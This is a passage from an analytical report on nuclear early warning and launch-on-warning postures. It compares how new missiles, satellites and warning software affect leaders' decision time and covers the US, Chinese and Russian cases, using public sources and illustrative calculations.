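Hypersonic weapons greatly shorten flight time when they replace ordinary cruise missiles. Russia's Zircon, a hypersonic cruise missile with a reported speed of Mach 6 to 8, would cover 1,000 km in about eight minutes, while a subsonic cruise missile would take more than an hour. But a ballistic missile would already cover that distance in about the same time as Zircon.

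The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* estimated that glide vehicles could cost a third more than ballistic missiles of the same range with manoeuvring warheads. If speed is not their main advantage over ballistic missiles, one reason for governments to buy them is to evade missile defences. The main American long-range interceptors cannot hit anything below about 100 km, and a glide vehicle spends most of its flight lower than that.

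### What satellites detect, and what they leave uncertain

Infrared satellites detect a glide vehicle launch as easily as an ICBM launch because both use large rockets. Tracking the glide vehicle after its rocket burns out is harder.

Tracy and Wright calculated how brightly a glide vehicle glows in infrared as friction with the air heats it, and compared the result with the sensitivity of two generations of American warning satellites. If a vehicle began gliding at 6 km/s, the older satellites, in service since the 1970s, could detect it for the first 19 minutes, or about three-quarters of its maximum glide range. The newer ones could detect it for nearly the whole glide.

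They also calculated how far a vehicle could turn after it became too dim to detect. By then it would have slowed to about 1.6 km/s and could move at most 200 km sideways and 400 km forward, so its possible targets would cover an area about the size of Pennsylvania. Ground radars would pick it up again within a few hundred kilometres.

Chambers and colleagues were less confident in existing satellites than Tracy and Wright. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as detection. Tracy and Wright show that a glide vehicle is bright enough to register on a sensor, but their model does not test the harder task of tracking it reliably during a large attack, with many other heat sources in view. Their figures for the newer satellites come from a hypothetical system in a 2004 study because the real specifications are secret. The Pentagon's decision to buy satellites designed to track glide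 vehicles suggests it does not consider the existing ones good enough.

Even perfect tracking of a glide vehicle would not reveal its target. Computers can predict a ballistic missile's target once its engines have stopped, but an intercontinental glide vehicle starting its glide could still reach places thousands of kilometres apart. Officials might be able to tell the president that it was heading for North America, but not whether it threatened Washington or the missile silos.

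Manoeuvring shortens a glide vehicle's range. Wright and Tracy modelled a vehicle at Mach 10 that turned 30 degrees and then turned back to its original heading. The two turns cut its glide from 985 km to 565 km and shifted its path sideways by only about 100 km. Uncertainty about the target is therefore greatest early in the flight and shrinks as the vehicle slows down.

Intercontinental glide vehicles are still rare. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Faces Wins, Losses With Hypersonic Weapons* dates the deployment of Russia's Avangard to 2019 and that of China's much shorter-range DF-17 to 2020. American programmes have concentrated on shorter-range weapons with conventional warheads. Hays writes that Russia has used hypersonic glide vehicles in Ukraine, but Wright and Tracy classify the best-known hypersonic weapon in that war, the Kinzhal, as an air-launched ballistic missile rather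 than a glide vehicle. It has fins that let it manoeuvre as it descends.

### Attack from orbit

A fractional orbital bombardment system puts a warhead into low orbit and brings it down before it completes a circuit of the Earth. The Soviet Union had one in service from 1969 to 1983. A 2021 Chinese test that sent a glide vehicle around the world revived interest in the idea. No government has announced that it has such a weapon in service today.

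The flight time of a warhead sent into orbit depends on its route. At an altitude of 150 km, the warhead moves over the ground at about 7.6 km/s. After the few minutes it takes to reach orbit, it could cover 10,000 km over the North Pole in about 22 minutes, arriving well before an ICBM on a standard path. A 30,000 km route over the South Pole would take more than an hour.

The southern route would still appeal to an attacker because it avoids the radars that face the Arctic. None of the five American radar sites that Knight-Boyle lists is in the southern United States, and even a radar at the target would give only about three minutes' warning of an object so low. Satellites would detect the launch, but officials might not recognise it as an attack because it would look much like an ordinary space launch. They also could not be sure of the target until the warhead began to leave orbit. A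 glide vehicle would keep the target uncertain for even longer.

### Cruise missiles

Cruise missiles fly at roughly the speed of an airliner and can stay close to the ground all the way to the target. They have no large rocket exhaust for warning satellites to detect. A radar at the target would detect a cruise missile flying at 50 metres less than two minutes before it arrived, and stealth shaping could reduce that warning further. From their greater height, radar aircraft can detect low-flying missiles much farther away, but only in the areas they are patrolling.

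Leaders might be unaware of a nuclear cruise missile designed to be hard to detect for nearly all of its flight. If they detected it early, they would have more time to decide than in an ICBM attack. Russia already has such a missile, the air-launched Kh-102, and the United States is developing one to replace its existing air-launched cruise missile.

A small nuclear reactor powers Russia's Burevestnik cruise missile, so it could fly a long, indirect route and approach from a direction that defenders do not watch. Russian officials said that it flew about 14,000 km in 15 hours in an October 2025 test. Outsiders cannot fully verify this claim, but if it is true, the missile averaged only about 930 km/h. At that speed, it could not hit silos or leaders before ICBMs did. It would affect warning because it would be hard to detect and its route would be hard to predict, but a large ICBM attack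 would already have triggered warnings by the time it arrived.

### Regional missiles with either kind of warhead

Some missiles, such as China's DF-26 and Russia's Iskander and Kinzhal, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Sensors can show that such a missile is coming and roughly where it will land, but not which type of warhead it carries. A government that waits to find out has to absorb the attack before deciding how to respond.

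Flight times within a region are short because the distances are short, and newer missile technology matters much less. A ballistic missile would take about seven minutes to cover the roughly 700 km between Islamabad and New Delhi. India and Pakistan have lived with flight times this short for decades.

Governments can resolve uncertainty about a missile's warhead by talking to each other. In November 2024 Russia fired an Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It carried none, and the Kremlin said it had notified the United States about thirty minutes before the launch. Such a message can prevent a dangerous misreading, but only if the receiving government believes it. An attacker who wanted surprise would have no reason to send one, or could send a false one.

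### Which weapon has which effect

The comparison is with an ICBM on a standard path.

| Weapon | Shorter flight | Later detection | Less certainty about the target | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New silo and mobile ICBMs | No | No, but solid fuel and mobility can hide preparations | No | Yars in service; Sarmat and Sentinel delayed |
| Submarine missile from close in, standard path | Yes: 12.5 minutes over 1,850 km | No | No | In service |
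| Submarine missile from close in, flattened path | Yes: about 7 minutes over 1,850 km | By radar | No | Physically possible with existing missiles; plans secret |
| Intercontinental glide vehicle | By a few minutes at some distances | By radar, but not at launch | Yes | Avangard in service |
| Fractional orbital system | Yes by the northern route, no by the southern | By radar, but not at launch | Yes | Tested by China in 2021; none announced in service |
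| Stealthy cruise missile | No | Yes | Yes | Kh-102 in service; new American missile in development |
| Nuclear-powered cruise missile | No | Yes | Yes | Burevestnik tested in 2025 |
| Regional missile with either warhead | Yes, because the distance is short | Depends on the type | Mainly about the warhead | DF-26, Iskander and Kinzhal in service |

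## Why vulnerable forces push states towards launch on warning

Lost minutes matter most to a government that expects to lose its missiles, or the means of commanding them, if it waits for an attack to land. Such a government has a reason to launch early, a predicament analysts call "use or lose". American commanders were reasoning this way by the 1960s. In a partly declassified 1968 history (National Security Archive, 2019), Strategic Air Command, which then ran US bombers and ICBMs, described launching on warning as the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles, which might otherwise stop the ICBMs from leaving their silos.

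A simple comparison captures the incentive. Suppose leaders receive a warning and believe with probability p that it is real. Let V stand for what they would gain by firing missiles they would otherwise lose, and C for the harm of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. Firing early then makes sense only if:

**p × V > (1 − p) × C**

Leaders have to be more than 99 per cent sure that a warning is real before launching if C is a hundred times V, but only more than 50 per cent sure if C and V are equal. Nobody can put real values on these terms, but comparing them shows that modernisation can have two opposing effects. Weapons that are harder to track give leaders a reason to wait because they make warnings less certain, while weapons that would destroy more of the force on the ground give them a reason to fire because they raise V. V is close to zero for a state whose surviving forces could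 still carry out all the retaliation its leaders wanted.

### How accuracy threatens silos

Engineers harden silos with concrete and steel, so a warhead has to explode close by to destroy the missile inside. The textbook formula for the chance that one warhead succeeds is:

**Single-shot kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ median miss distance)²)**

The lethal radius is the distance within which the explosion destroys the target. The median miss distance is the distance from the target within which half of all warheads land. The following figures are invented round numbers for an attack on 100 silos by warheads with a lethal radius of 200 metres.

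| Median miss distance | Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Silos left after one warhead each | Silos left after two each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 metres | 0.50 | 50 | 25 |
| 100 metres | 0.94 | 6 | Fewer than 1 |

If an attack would leave a quarter of the force intact, halving the miss distance would leave almost nothing. Doubling the lethal radius would have the same effect, but that requires an explosion about eight times as powerful. Better guidance has therefore done more than bigger bombs to endanger silos.

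A real attack would be less effective. If one warhead in ten failed for mechanical reasons, about 16 of the 100 silos would survive an attack with one accurate warhead per silo, and two or three would survive an attack with two per silo. The first explosions could also destroy warheads arriving just behind them, an effect known as fratricide. But planners in the targeted state cannot count on such failures and will tend to assume that the attack would work.

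### The dispute over the submarine-warhead fuze

The 100-kiloton W76 is the most numerous warhead in the American arsenal, and the Navy carries it on Trident submarine missiles. When the government refurbished it to last until 2040 or later, engineers also replaced the fuze, the part that controls when the warhead explodes.

A warhead comes down at a slant, so one that is flying slightly too far passes over the silo. An older fuze, set to a fixed height, detonates it beyond the silo. The new fuze measures the warhead's height during its approach and, if the warhead is going to overshoot, detonates it earlier and higher, while it is still close enough to destroy the silo. The warheads' paths stay the same, but more of them explode within lethal range.

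*How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) calculated that the fuze and related improvements had roughly tripled the overall killing power of American ballistic missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' summary of the same analysis, *Warhead “Super-Fuze” Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force*, says that the share of American submarine warheads able to destroy hardened targets rose from about 20 per cent to 100 per cent in the decade to 2017. The paper concluded that other governments would increasingly regard the submarines as first-strike weapons and plan for the worst. Postol has since repeated the argument in the online magazine Responsible Statecraft, where he says he expects China and Russia to put their forces on still higher alert, making them more likely to fire on a false warning.

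The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that builds American warheads, denies that the fuze gives the W76 any new military capability. Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* contrasts this denial with the Obama administration's promise, in its 2010 nuclear review, not to add new capabilities. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a new capability. Officials can say that nothing is new because the yield and the missile are unchanged and the military already had other warheads for attacking silos. But Russian and Chinese planners would now count many more American warheads that could destroy a silo.

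The analysts' conclusion about alert levels is harder to establish. A fuze that helps warheads destroy silos does nothing against a submarine at sea or a truck-mounted missile that has moved, so an American president would still have to expect Russian retaliation. It is not publicly known how far the fuze, rather than other American programmes, has influenced Russian or Chinese plans.

### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

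States put missiles on trucks and submarines so that an attacker will not know where to aim. Artificial intelligence could weaken that protection by searching images and sensor recordings faster than people can. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) cites a Chinese writer who complained, in connection with stealth aircraft, that human analysts cannot keep up with the growing number of satellite images.

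Speed matters because the area where a mobile launcher could be grows with the square of the time since it was last seen. Suppose a launcher can drive at 40 km/h in any direction and a warhead would destroy it within 3 km (both figures are invented). Thirty minutes after a sighting, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres, and an attacker would need about 44 warheads to cover it. After ten minutes, the circle is about 140 square kilometres and five warheads would be enough. Software that saved twenty minutes of image analysis would therefore make an impractical attack look feasible, provided that a weapon could also arrive within those ten minutes.

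To disarm an opponent, however, the attacker would have to do this for nearly every launcher at once. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of keeping track of each of fifty launchers, the chance of keeping track of all fifty would be only about 61 per cent. Tunnels, decoys and bad weather would lower that chance further. But the defender does not know the attacker's success rate and may fear that it is higher than it is.

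Submarines are even harder to track. A submarine moving quietly at 10 km/h can be anywhere within an area of about 180,000 square kilometres a day after it was last located. Machine learning can help separate a submarine's sound from the noise of ships, waves and marine life, but only if a microphone has picked up that sound. No public evidence shows that any navy can continuously track an opponent's whole missile-submarine fleet.

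New missiles can also make submarines safer. In July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile that flew more than 7,200 km. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) believe it was a JL-2 (*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*). From waters near China, that range covers Alaska and Hawaii, but to hit the rest of the United States a crew with JL-2s would have to sail far into the Pacific, within reach of American anti-submarine forces. The Pentagon estimates that China has already replaced its deployed JL-2s with the longer-range JL-3, which lets crews stay closer to China.

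### Conventional strikes and anti-satellite weapons

An attacker may not need nuclear weapons to damage a nuclear force. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and in June 2025 drones hidden in trucks hit bombers at several Russian bases, including types that carry nuclear cruise missiles. Russia did not answer either attack with nuclear weapons. This suggests that a strike on nuclear forces does not always lead quickly to a launch, although neither attack came close to threatening Russia's ability to retaliate.

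American bases have a similar weakness. General Stephen Davis, head of Air Force Global Strike Command, told the Senate that drones had intruded at five of his command's eight bases in 2025. He added in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (Davis, 2026) that existing equipment had missed some of the drones at Barksdale, a bomber base in Louisiana. Drones could threaten bombers parked in the open far more easily than missiles in silos.

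In a war over Taiwan, American forces trying to protect their ships might attack the bases of China's DF-26 missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, or the headquarters that direct them. Chinese leaders could mistake those strikes for the start of an attempt to destroy China's nuclear forces. *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021), a report to Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, listed this mixing of conventional and nuclear forces among the ways a regional war could turn nuclear, along with the false alarms that might follow if China moved to launch on warning.

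Anti-satellite weapons threaten the warning and communications that a launch decision depends on. China destroyed one of its own satellites in low orbit with a missile in 2007, and Russia did the same in 2021. Most infrared warning satellites are much higher, at about 36,000 km, where no state has publicly shown that it can destroy one. Jamming, lasers or another satellite sent alongside might still work against them. A state that lost its warning satellites would be less certain of any later alarm and might also treat the loss as the first move of a nuclear attack. In its 2018 nuclear review, the Pentagon said that an attack on American warning or command systems could lead the United States to consider a nuclear response.

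### Missile defence and Golden Dome

Missile defence adds to use-or-lose pressure when it could stop the few missiles that survive a first strike. The United States has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. If China launched 100 missiles at once, the United States could fire interceptors at fewer than half of them. If a first strike had left China with ten missiles, the United States could fire four interceptors at each. A government that worries about this can build more missiles, hide them better, or plan to launch them all before the attack lands.

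For years, American officials said that homeland missile defence was for small attacks by countries such as North Korea, and that they relied on deterrence against Russia and China. President Donald Trump changed that aim in January 2025 with an executive order for a shield against missiles from any adversary, including the largest powers. The order calls for interceptors in orbit and ways to defeat missiles before launch. The project was soon renamed Golden Dome, and in May 2025 Trump put its cost at $175 billion and said it would be working by the end of his term. The Congressional Budget Office had just estimated that space-based interceptors able to stop only one or two North Korean missiles would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years.

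That same month Russia and China issued a joint statement calling the project deeply destabilising. They objected that it ignores the link between offensive and defensive weapons. The plan to destroy missiles before launch strengthens their case, since a state could start a war with weapons that can do this. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) describes a November 2025 policy paper in which China accused the United States of deliberately blurring the line between missile defence and offence. China also said in the paper that it was improving its early warning, rapid response and ability to penetrate defences.

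Orbiting interceptors would give a state a reason to launch many missiles at once. Because the interceptors circle the Earth, only a small share would be close enough to a given missile field at any moment to stop missiles launched from it, and a salvo from one area could overwhelm them. Missiles launched a few at a time by crews who had survived an attack would be easier to stop.

Russia and China have other responses that do not depend on speed, such as evading defences with glide vehicles, nuclear-powered cruise missiles or orbital weapons. Davis told the Senate that the DF-5C, a large ICBM that China displayed in September 2025, may be able to attack from orbit. Defences might reduce pressure on the United States to launch on warning if they protected its silos and command posts, and the order lists a secure second strike among its aims. These effects depend heavily on what the Pentagon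 manages to build, but Russia and China have to plan years ahead and are unlikely to assume that the project will fail.

### China's early warning counterstrike

China promised in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. For decades it kept a small arsenal and held that it did not need early warning because some of its weapons would survive an attack. Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that American weapons able to prevent Chinese retaliation might create "strong pressures" on China to enlarge its force or adopt a posture such as launch on warning.

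China's arsenal grew from about 200 warheads in 2020 to 600 in 2024, by the Pentagon's estimates. In 2021 outside analysts discovered three new silo fields in northern and north-western China, with room for about 320 missiles. Another 30 new silos at older sites bring the number of new silos to about 350.

The Pentagon believes that China is also moving towards launch on warning, which Chinese military writers call "early warning counterstrike". It believes China has loaded solid-fuel DF-31 missiles into more than 100 of the new silos. In its annual report on China's military, published in December 2025, it judged that Chinese satellites and radars could probably support a launch before enemy warheads exploded. In the same report, the Pentagon disclosed that China had fired several ICBMs in quick succession in December 2024, which it took to be practice for launching from silos. According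 to The Washington Times (2025), the Pentagon expects China to keep refining and practising launch on warning for the rest of the decade.

Some Chinese texts support this reading. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture*, quotes a 2013 Academy of Military Science textbook that describes a counterattack after enemy missiles are launched but before they explode. Researchers at the Rocket Force's engineering university have since described the idea as a new form of defence. Cheng concludes that China is probably adopting the posture, with some of its silos on alert. Richter and Tom add that the head of a Rocket Force research office won praise for removing security measures that slowed command.

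The evidence has several weaknesses:

- Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, a study for the US defence department, found that China had the warning systems, alert missiles and command structures for a basic version. They judged that it did not appear to have made the shift.
- Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists, who watch the silo fields through commercial satellite images, could not confirm that China had loaded 100 missiles. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, allows that the Pentagon may have intelligence from other sources.
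- A loaded missile may have no warhead, since China has long stored the two apart. Kristensen (2026) calls even the estimate of 34 deployed warheads very uncertain.
- Fast launches are useful to a state that has ridden out an attack as well as to one that has not, so the December 2024 test fits either plan.
- The 2020 edition of the military textbook stresses readiness but no longer mentions launching before impact. Cheng thinks that its authors wanted to keep both options open. She also warns that such texts do not necessarily express the views of China's leaders.

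China's own statements do not settle whether the Pentagon's account is right. Liang thinks the November 2025 policy paper falls short of confirming it, although the paper mentions rapid response and early warning, which such a posture would need. According to Reuters, China has dismissed reports of a military build-up as attempts to "smear and defame" it. Critics also disagree about whether the Pentagon overstates or understates China's nuclear forces. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) argues that American estimates of the arsenal may be too low.

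The evidence indicates that China has built most of what it would need to launch some missiles on warning. It is unknown whether its leaders have ordered the Rocket Force to be ready to do so every day.

China's motive is also uncertain. Cunningham (2023), in *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program*, wrote that nobody outside China knew why it was building up its nuclear forces so quickly. Vulnerability is a good explanation for some of the build-up. Retired Major General Yao Yunzhu, whom Cheng cites, has linked Chinese doubts about the no-first-use promise to American missile defences and conventional strike weapons. But Cheng also reports arguments that China's leaders want great-power status, or more freedom to act against Taiwan.

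The silos are consistent with more than one motive. If survival were the only goal, mobile missiles and submarines would be a more obvious choice than fixed silos that satellites can photograph. Yet 320 silos could help missiles survive even if many were empty, because an attacker would not know which to ignore. To aim two warheads at each silo, the United States would need 640, more than a third of the warheads it has deployed. The silos would also suit a government that wanted missiles it could fire within minutes.

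By a rough calculation, China would have about thirteen minutes to find its leaders, brief them and reach a decision if the United States launched an ICBM at it. The missile would take about thirty minutes to arrive, and the Pentagon says that a warning from China's satellites can reach a command centre three to four minutes after a launch. Sending the order, launching China's missiles and getting them clear would take another thirteen minutes if China needed as long as the United States does in Blair's timeline. An attack from a submarine would leave less time. Cunningham writes that members of the Politburo Standing Committee and the Central Military Commission, the top party and military bodies, must agree before China launches. Requiring a group to agree provides a check that is missing when one president decides, but the group takes longer to assemble. To gain time, Xi Jinping could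 reserve the decision for himself or let commanders launch without him. Cheng thinks that Xi would be reluctant to let commanders decide, because he has centralised power and seems to distrust the Rocket Force.

It is also unclear how China would guard against a false alarm. Korda notes that it seems to be building the same pairing of satellites and radars that the United States and Russia use to confirm an attack. Richter and Tom doubt that China will require confirmation from both before launching, because its military researchers seem more interested in speed and in combining data from all sensors into a single assessment. They add that nobody outside China can judge this with much confidence.

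Launch on warning is hard to reconcile with China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. In 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that putting ICBMs on such a posture called the promise into question, as Responsible Statecraft (2022) reported. China could reply that an enemy who has fired first has already used nuclear weapons. That defence fails if the warning is false, because China would then have broken its promise without meaning to.

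### Russia's longer experience

Russia is better able than China to launch on warning and has more reason to do so. It puts more of its deployed warheads on land-based missiles than on submarines, and it usually has fewer submarines at sea than the United States.

The declassified record on Soviet planning is thin. According to the National Security Archive, by about 1970 Soviet planners were considering a first strike, launch on warning, and retaliation after riding out an attack. Senior officials at first thought launch on warning impossible because their sensors were too poor. Blair argued that it became central to Soviet and later Russian plans as those sensors improved. The American posture also moved towards launch on warning as sensors improved. Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, when the first infrared warning satellites were coming into use, recalled practising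 launch on warning about a hundred times. In both countries, better sensors did at least as much to make launch on warning possible as to give leaders more time to think.

President Vladimir Putin's remarks in October 2018 strongly suggested, in the archive's view, that Russia still plans to strike back on warning. Russia's published nuclear doctrine supports this reading, since it lists reliable information about a ballistic missile attack on Russia among the conditions that could lead to nuclear use. In 2024 the government added a large-scale launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that cross the Russian border. Many such weapons carry conventional warheads, so the revision widens the range of warnings that could prompt a decision about nuclear use. The doctrine permits a nuclear response in these cases but does not require one.

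Russia has also prepared for the loss of its leaders with a system called Perimeter, which could pass on launch orders after an attack. If Russian leaders trust it, they have less need to decide on retaliation before incoming warheads land.

### The case for waiting

Opponents of launch on warning argue that submarines remove the need for it. A Columbia-class submarine will carry sixteen missiles, so with four warheads on each, one boat that survived an attack could deliver 64 warheads. A president who is confident that a boat would survive to retaliate gains little by rushing to fire the ICBMs. V in the comparison above is therefore small, and even a slight chance of a false alarm is a reason to wait. On this view, replacing ageing submarines with quieter ones gives leaders more time to decide.

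A government has to launch a silo missile within thirty minutes only if it has decided that it must not lose the missile. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under President John F. Kennedy, seems to have believed this. An Air Force general once told him that warning satellites would allow the United States to fire before an attack landed. A witness recalled that McNamara was furious and said that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minutemen to be sure that enough survived. Officials in the Carter administration later wrote that a president could decide within minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

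William Odom, an Army officer on Carter's White House staff, also disputed the military value of a quick launch. He wrote in 1979 that warning systems were not reliable enough to establish that the ICBMs were under attack. He added that the American missiles would hit silos the Soviet missiles had already left, and that the American explosions might destroy American warheads arriving in a later wave.

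The usual argument for keeping the option of launch on warning is that it deters an attack even if no president ever uses it. Harold Brown, later Carter's defence secretary, argued in 1970 that the possibility of launch on warning made an attack on the Minuteman fields risky and unattractive. The Reagan administration directed that the United States should not rely on launch on warning irrevocably, but should leave Soviet planners very unsure whether it would be used. However, a capability real enough to worry an opponent would also make it possible to launch in response to a false alarm.

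Riding out an attack also depends on leaders and command links surviving it. Submarines offer less reassurance to China, which has few of them and less experience of keeping them at sea. They offer none to a country such as North Korea, which has no dependable missile submarine. New submarines can also reduce the pressure on one side to launch on warning while increasing it on the other. The Trident missiles that would let an American president wait also carry improved warheads that threaten Russian and Chinese silos.

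### Whether the United States needs Sentinel

Supporters and opponents of Sentinel, the missile that will replace Minuteman III, disagree over the same argument. Davis told the Senate that ICBMs are the "most responsive component" of the American force, and the Air Force wants to keep them in service without a gap.

Other supporters put more emphasis on how many targets an attacker would have to hit. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, a reply to critics of the ICBM force, points to 400 missiles spread over 450 silos, with 45 underground launch centres and aircraft that can also launch them. At two warheads for each silo and launch centre, Russia would need 990 warheads, more than half of those it has deployed, to destroy missiles that carry only one each. Without the silos, an attacker could do great damage to the remaining forces by hitting a few submarine and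 bomber bases, perhaps even with conventional weapons. Supporters also want ICBMs as a backup in case someone learns to find submarines at sea.

That article disputes that the United States has a launch-on-warning doctrine, citing a State Department fact sheet that denies it. However, the official position only rules out relying on a quick launch and keeps the option of one.

Critics reply that silo missiles create the president's thirty-minute deadline, and that submarines already provide retaliation without one. They add that a force meant to draw hundreds of warheads would bring enormous explosions and fallout to the middle of the country. George W. Bush, as a candidate, and Barack Obama, as president, questioned the high alert or the planning behind it, but neither changed the posture in office.

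The two arguments for Sentinel have different consequences for decision time. The first is that an attacker would have to use many warheads to destroy the missiles. This holds even if the president never plans to launch them on warning, so the United States could buy Sentinel and still plan to ride out an attack. The second argument, that the missiles can respond fastest, strengthens the case for keeping them ready to launch at short notice, with a deadline to launch before incoming warheads destroy them. Sentinel would keep a force that can be launched on warning in service for decades, without shortening the decision window. Each president would have to decide whether to treat the expected loss of the missiles as a deadline for launching them.

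## New sensors and the automated processing of warnings

A president who plans to launch on warning has to act on the information available from sensors and software at the time. The United States is replacing both. It is adding many small satellites in low orbit to a handful of large ones in much higher orbits, and its contractors are writing new software to combine the data. Russia is trying to keep its warning satellites and radars working during a war, and China is building its first full warning system.

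### From a hot spot to a warning report

The telescope on an infrared satellite focuses light onto a chip called a focal plane array, which turns the light into an image. A large missile shows up as a bright point for the three to five minutes that its engines burn. Sunlit clouds, forest fires and gas flares are bright too, so software has to remove this background, known as clutter.

The basic method is to compare each image with the one before and discard whatever has not changed. This works well from geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, where a satellite stays over the same part of the Earth. A satellite 1,000 km up moves over the ground at more than 6 km a second, so the clouds shift from one image to the next and the software has to line up each pair before comparing them.

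*Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, describes the next processing steps for the newest American satellites. An onboard processor links the remaining detections into a two-dimensional track, which records the object's position, motion across the image and brightness. The satellite sends the track to the ground as a standard message. One satellite can measure an object's direction but not its distance, so a ground computer combines tracks from satellites at different angles into a three-dimensional track.

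Brightness and burn time also help to identify the missile, because they differ between types of rocket. Software can compare a new track with recordings of earlier launches. If the track matches a short-range type, the missile probably cannot reach North America. The comparison is least reliable for new weapons, because few recordings of them exist.

The tracks then go to the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system. According to the Congressional Research Service, it combines data from satellites, ground radars and sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Computers match the radar tracks to the satellite tracks, count the missiles and predict where each will land. These results are the basis for characterising the attack, since a pattern of predicted impacts on silos suggests a different kind of attack from a single predicted impact on Washington. They go to the teams at NORAD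 and Strategic Command, who make the first human assessment.

### How much of this is machine learning

For decades, computers have done nearly all the work that comes before that human judgement. It is much harder to establish how much of the software uses machine learning. GAO describes the programs that remove clutter as algorithms, a word that covers hand-written rules as well as machine learning.

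Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect warning systems to use artificial intelligence to combine sensor data, tell warheads from decoys and reduce false alarms. They infer this from official statements and do not document a system that does it. They also mention that OpenAI has let cleared researchers at the three American nuclear weapons laboratories test its models, but this is weak evidence about warning systems because the laboratories do not run them.

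Strategic Command's 2025 statement to Congress suggests that it still had work to do before adopting machine learning in nuclear systems. In a passage quoted by Hays, the command said it needed data scientists and saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" the technology.

For air surveillance, NORAD has tested a program called Pathfinder, which uses machine learning to combine data from military and civilian radars that detect aircraft and cruise missiles, including data that older software discarded. The public evidence suggests that the missile-warning chain runs on fixed rules and that using machine learning to interpret a missile attack is still a proposal.

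### From a few large satellites to many small ones

The main American warning satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). The Space Force is replacing them with Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR) satellites, which are more sensitive but follow a similar design. The Space Development Agency, which the Pentagon set up in 2019, is building a "tracking layer" of small satellites in low orbit. It orders them about every two years in batches called tranches.

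| System | Orbit | Satellites in orbit | Planned | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIRS | Geosynchronous | 6, plus sensors on other satellites | No more | In service |
| Next-Gen OPIR | Geosynchronous and polar | First launch planned for 2026 | 4 | No money for the polar pair in the 2027 request |
| Medium-orbit layer | Medium | First launch planned for 2026 | 24 to 36 | In development |
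| Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor | Low | 2 prototypes | 18 similar satellites, within tranche 3 | Ordered in July |
| Tracking layer | Low | 8 demonstration satellites | 28 in tranche 1, 54 in tranche 2, 108 in tranche 3 | No tranche 1 tracking satellites launched by 10 October |

The network of small satellites is meant to be harder to disable than the existing system and better at tracking glide vehicles. An attacker could cripple the existing system by disabling a few satellites in predictable positions, whereas losing one small satellite among many would matter little. Glide vehicles are much dimmer than a rocket exhaust, but they should be easier to detect from closer range because infrared light weakens with the square of distance. An object looks about 320 times as bright from 2,000 km as from 36,000 km. A closer sensor can also locate an object more accurately. If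 its aim is off by 50 millionths of a radian (a hypothetical figure), it misplaces the object by 100 metres at 2,000 km and by 1.8 km at 36,000 km.

Earlier tracking would help most with glide vehicles, because they can turn between rocket burnout and the first radar contact. Low-orbit satellites could track their heat during that period and detect a turn sooner.

These advantages require many satellites, because each can watch a given place for only about ten minutes. Each satellite lasts about five years, so the agency would have to replace an average of 38 a year to maintain the 190 planned for the first three operational tranches.

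### Delays, and the argument over the Arctic

Breaking Defense's *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025) reported that the first of the large replacement satellites had missed its planned 2025 launch. MeriTalk attributes the delay to technical problems and a queue for rockets. SpaceWar's *Raytheon Hands Over Second Next-Gen OPIR Sensor* later described the first satellite as complete and ready for launch.

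The two polar satellites may never be launched. They would spend most of each orbit high above the Arctic, which Russian and Chinese ICBMs would cross on their way to the United States. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes no money for them, after $436.5 million in 2026. OKDIARIO's *Northrop Grumman delivers a missile-warning sensor*, which quotes the official budget table, puts the request at about $3.56 billion for the low-orbit satellites and $1.41 billion for those in medium orbit. The Space Force argues that these two groups will cover the Arctic instead, but the House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill authorises $415 million to continue the polar programme, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Space Force FY27 Budget Request for Key Orbital Capabilities*.

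The committee has reason to be cautious, because few of the replacements are in orbit. The agency planned to launch tranche 1 tracking satellites in April 2025, then postponed the launch to that autumn. Wall (2026), in *SpaceX launches 21 satellites to orbit for the US military*, counted 84 tranche 1 satellites launched by 10 October 2026, all of which relay data. ExecutiveGov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites* reports that the tranche will begin military service in 2027.

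Full capability depends on tranches 1, 2 and 3 working together, and the agency does not plan to begin launching tranche 3 until 2029. It ordered 72 tranche 3 satellites in December 2025 and another 36 in July 2026. *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion* describes the aim as "global stereo coverage", which means two satellites watching every place at once. If tranche 1 tracking satellites launch in 2027 and last five years, they will need replacing from about 2032. A three-year delay to tranche 3 would therefore mean that its first satellites arrived as those in tranche 1 were wearing out.

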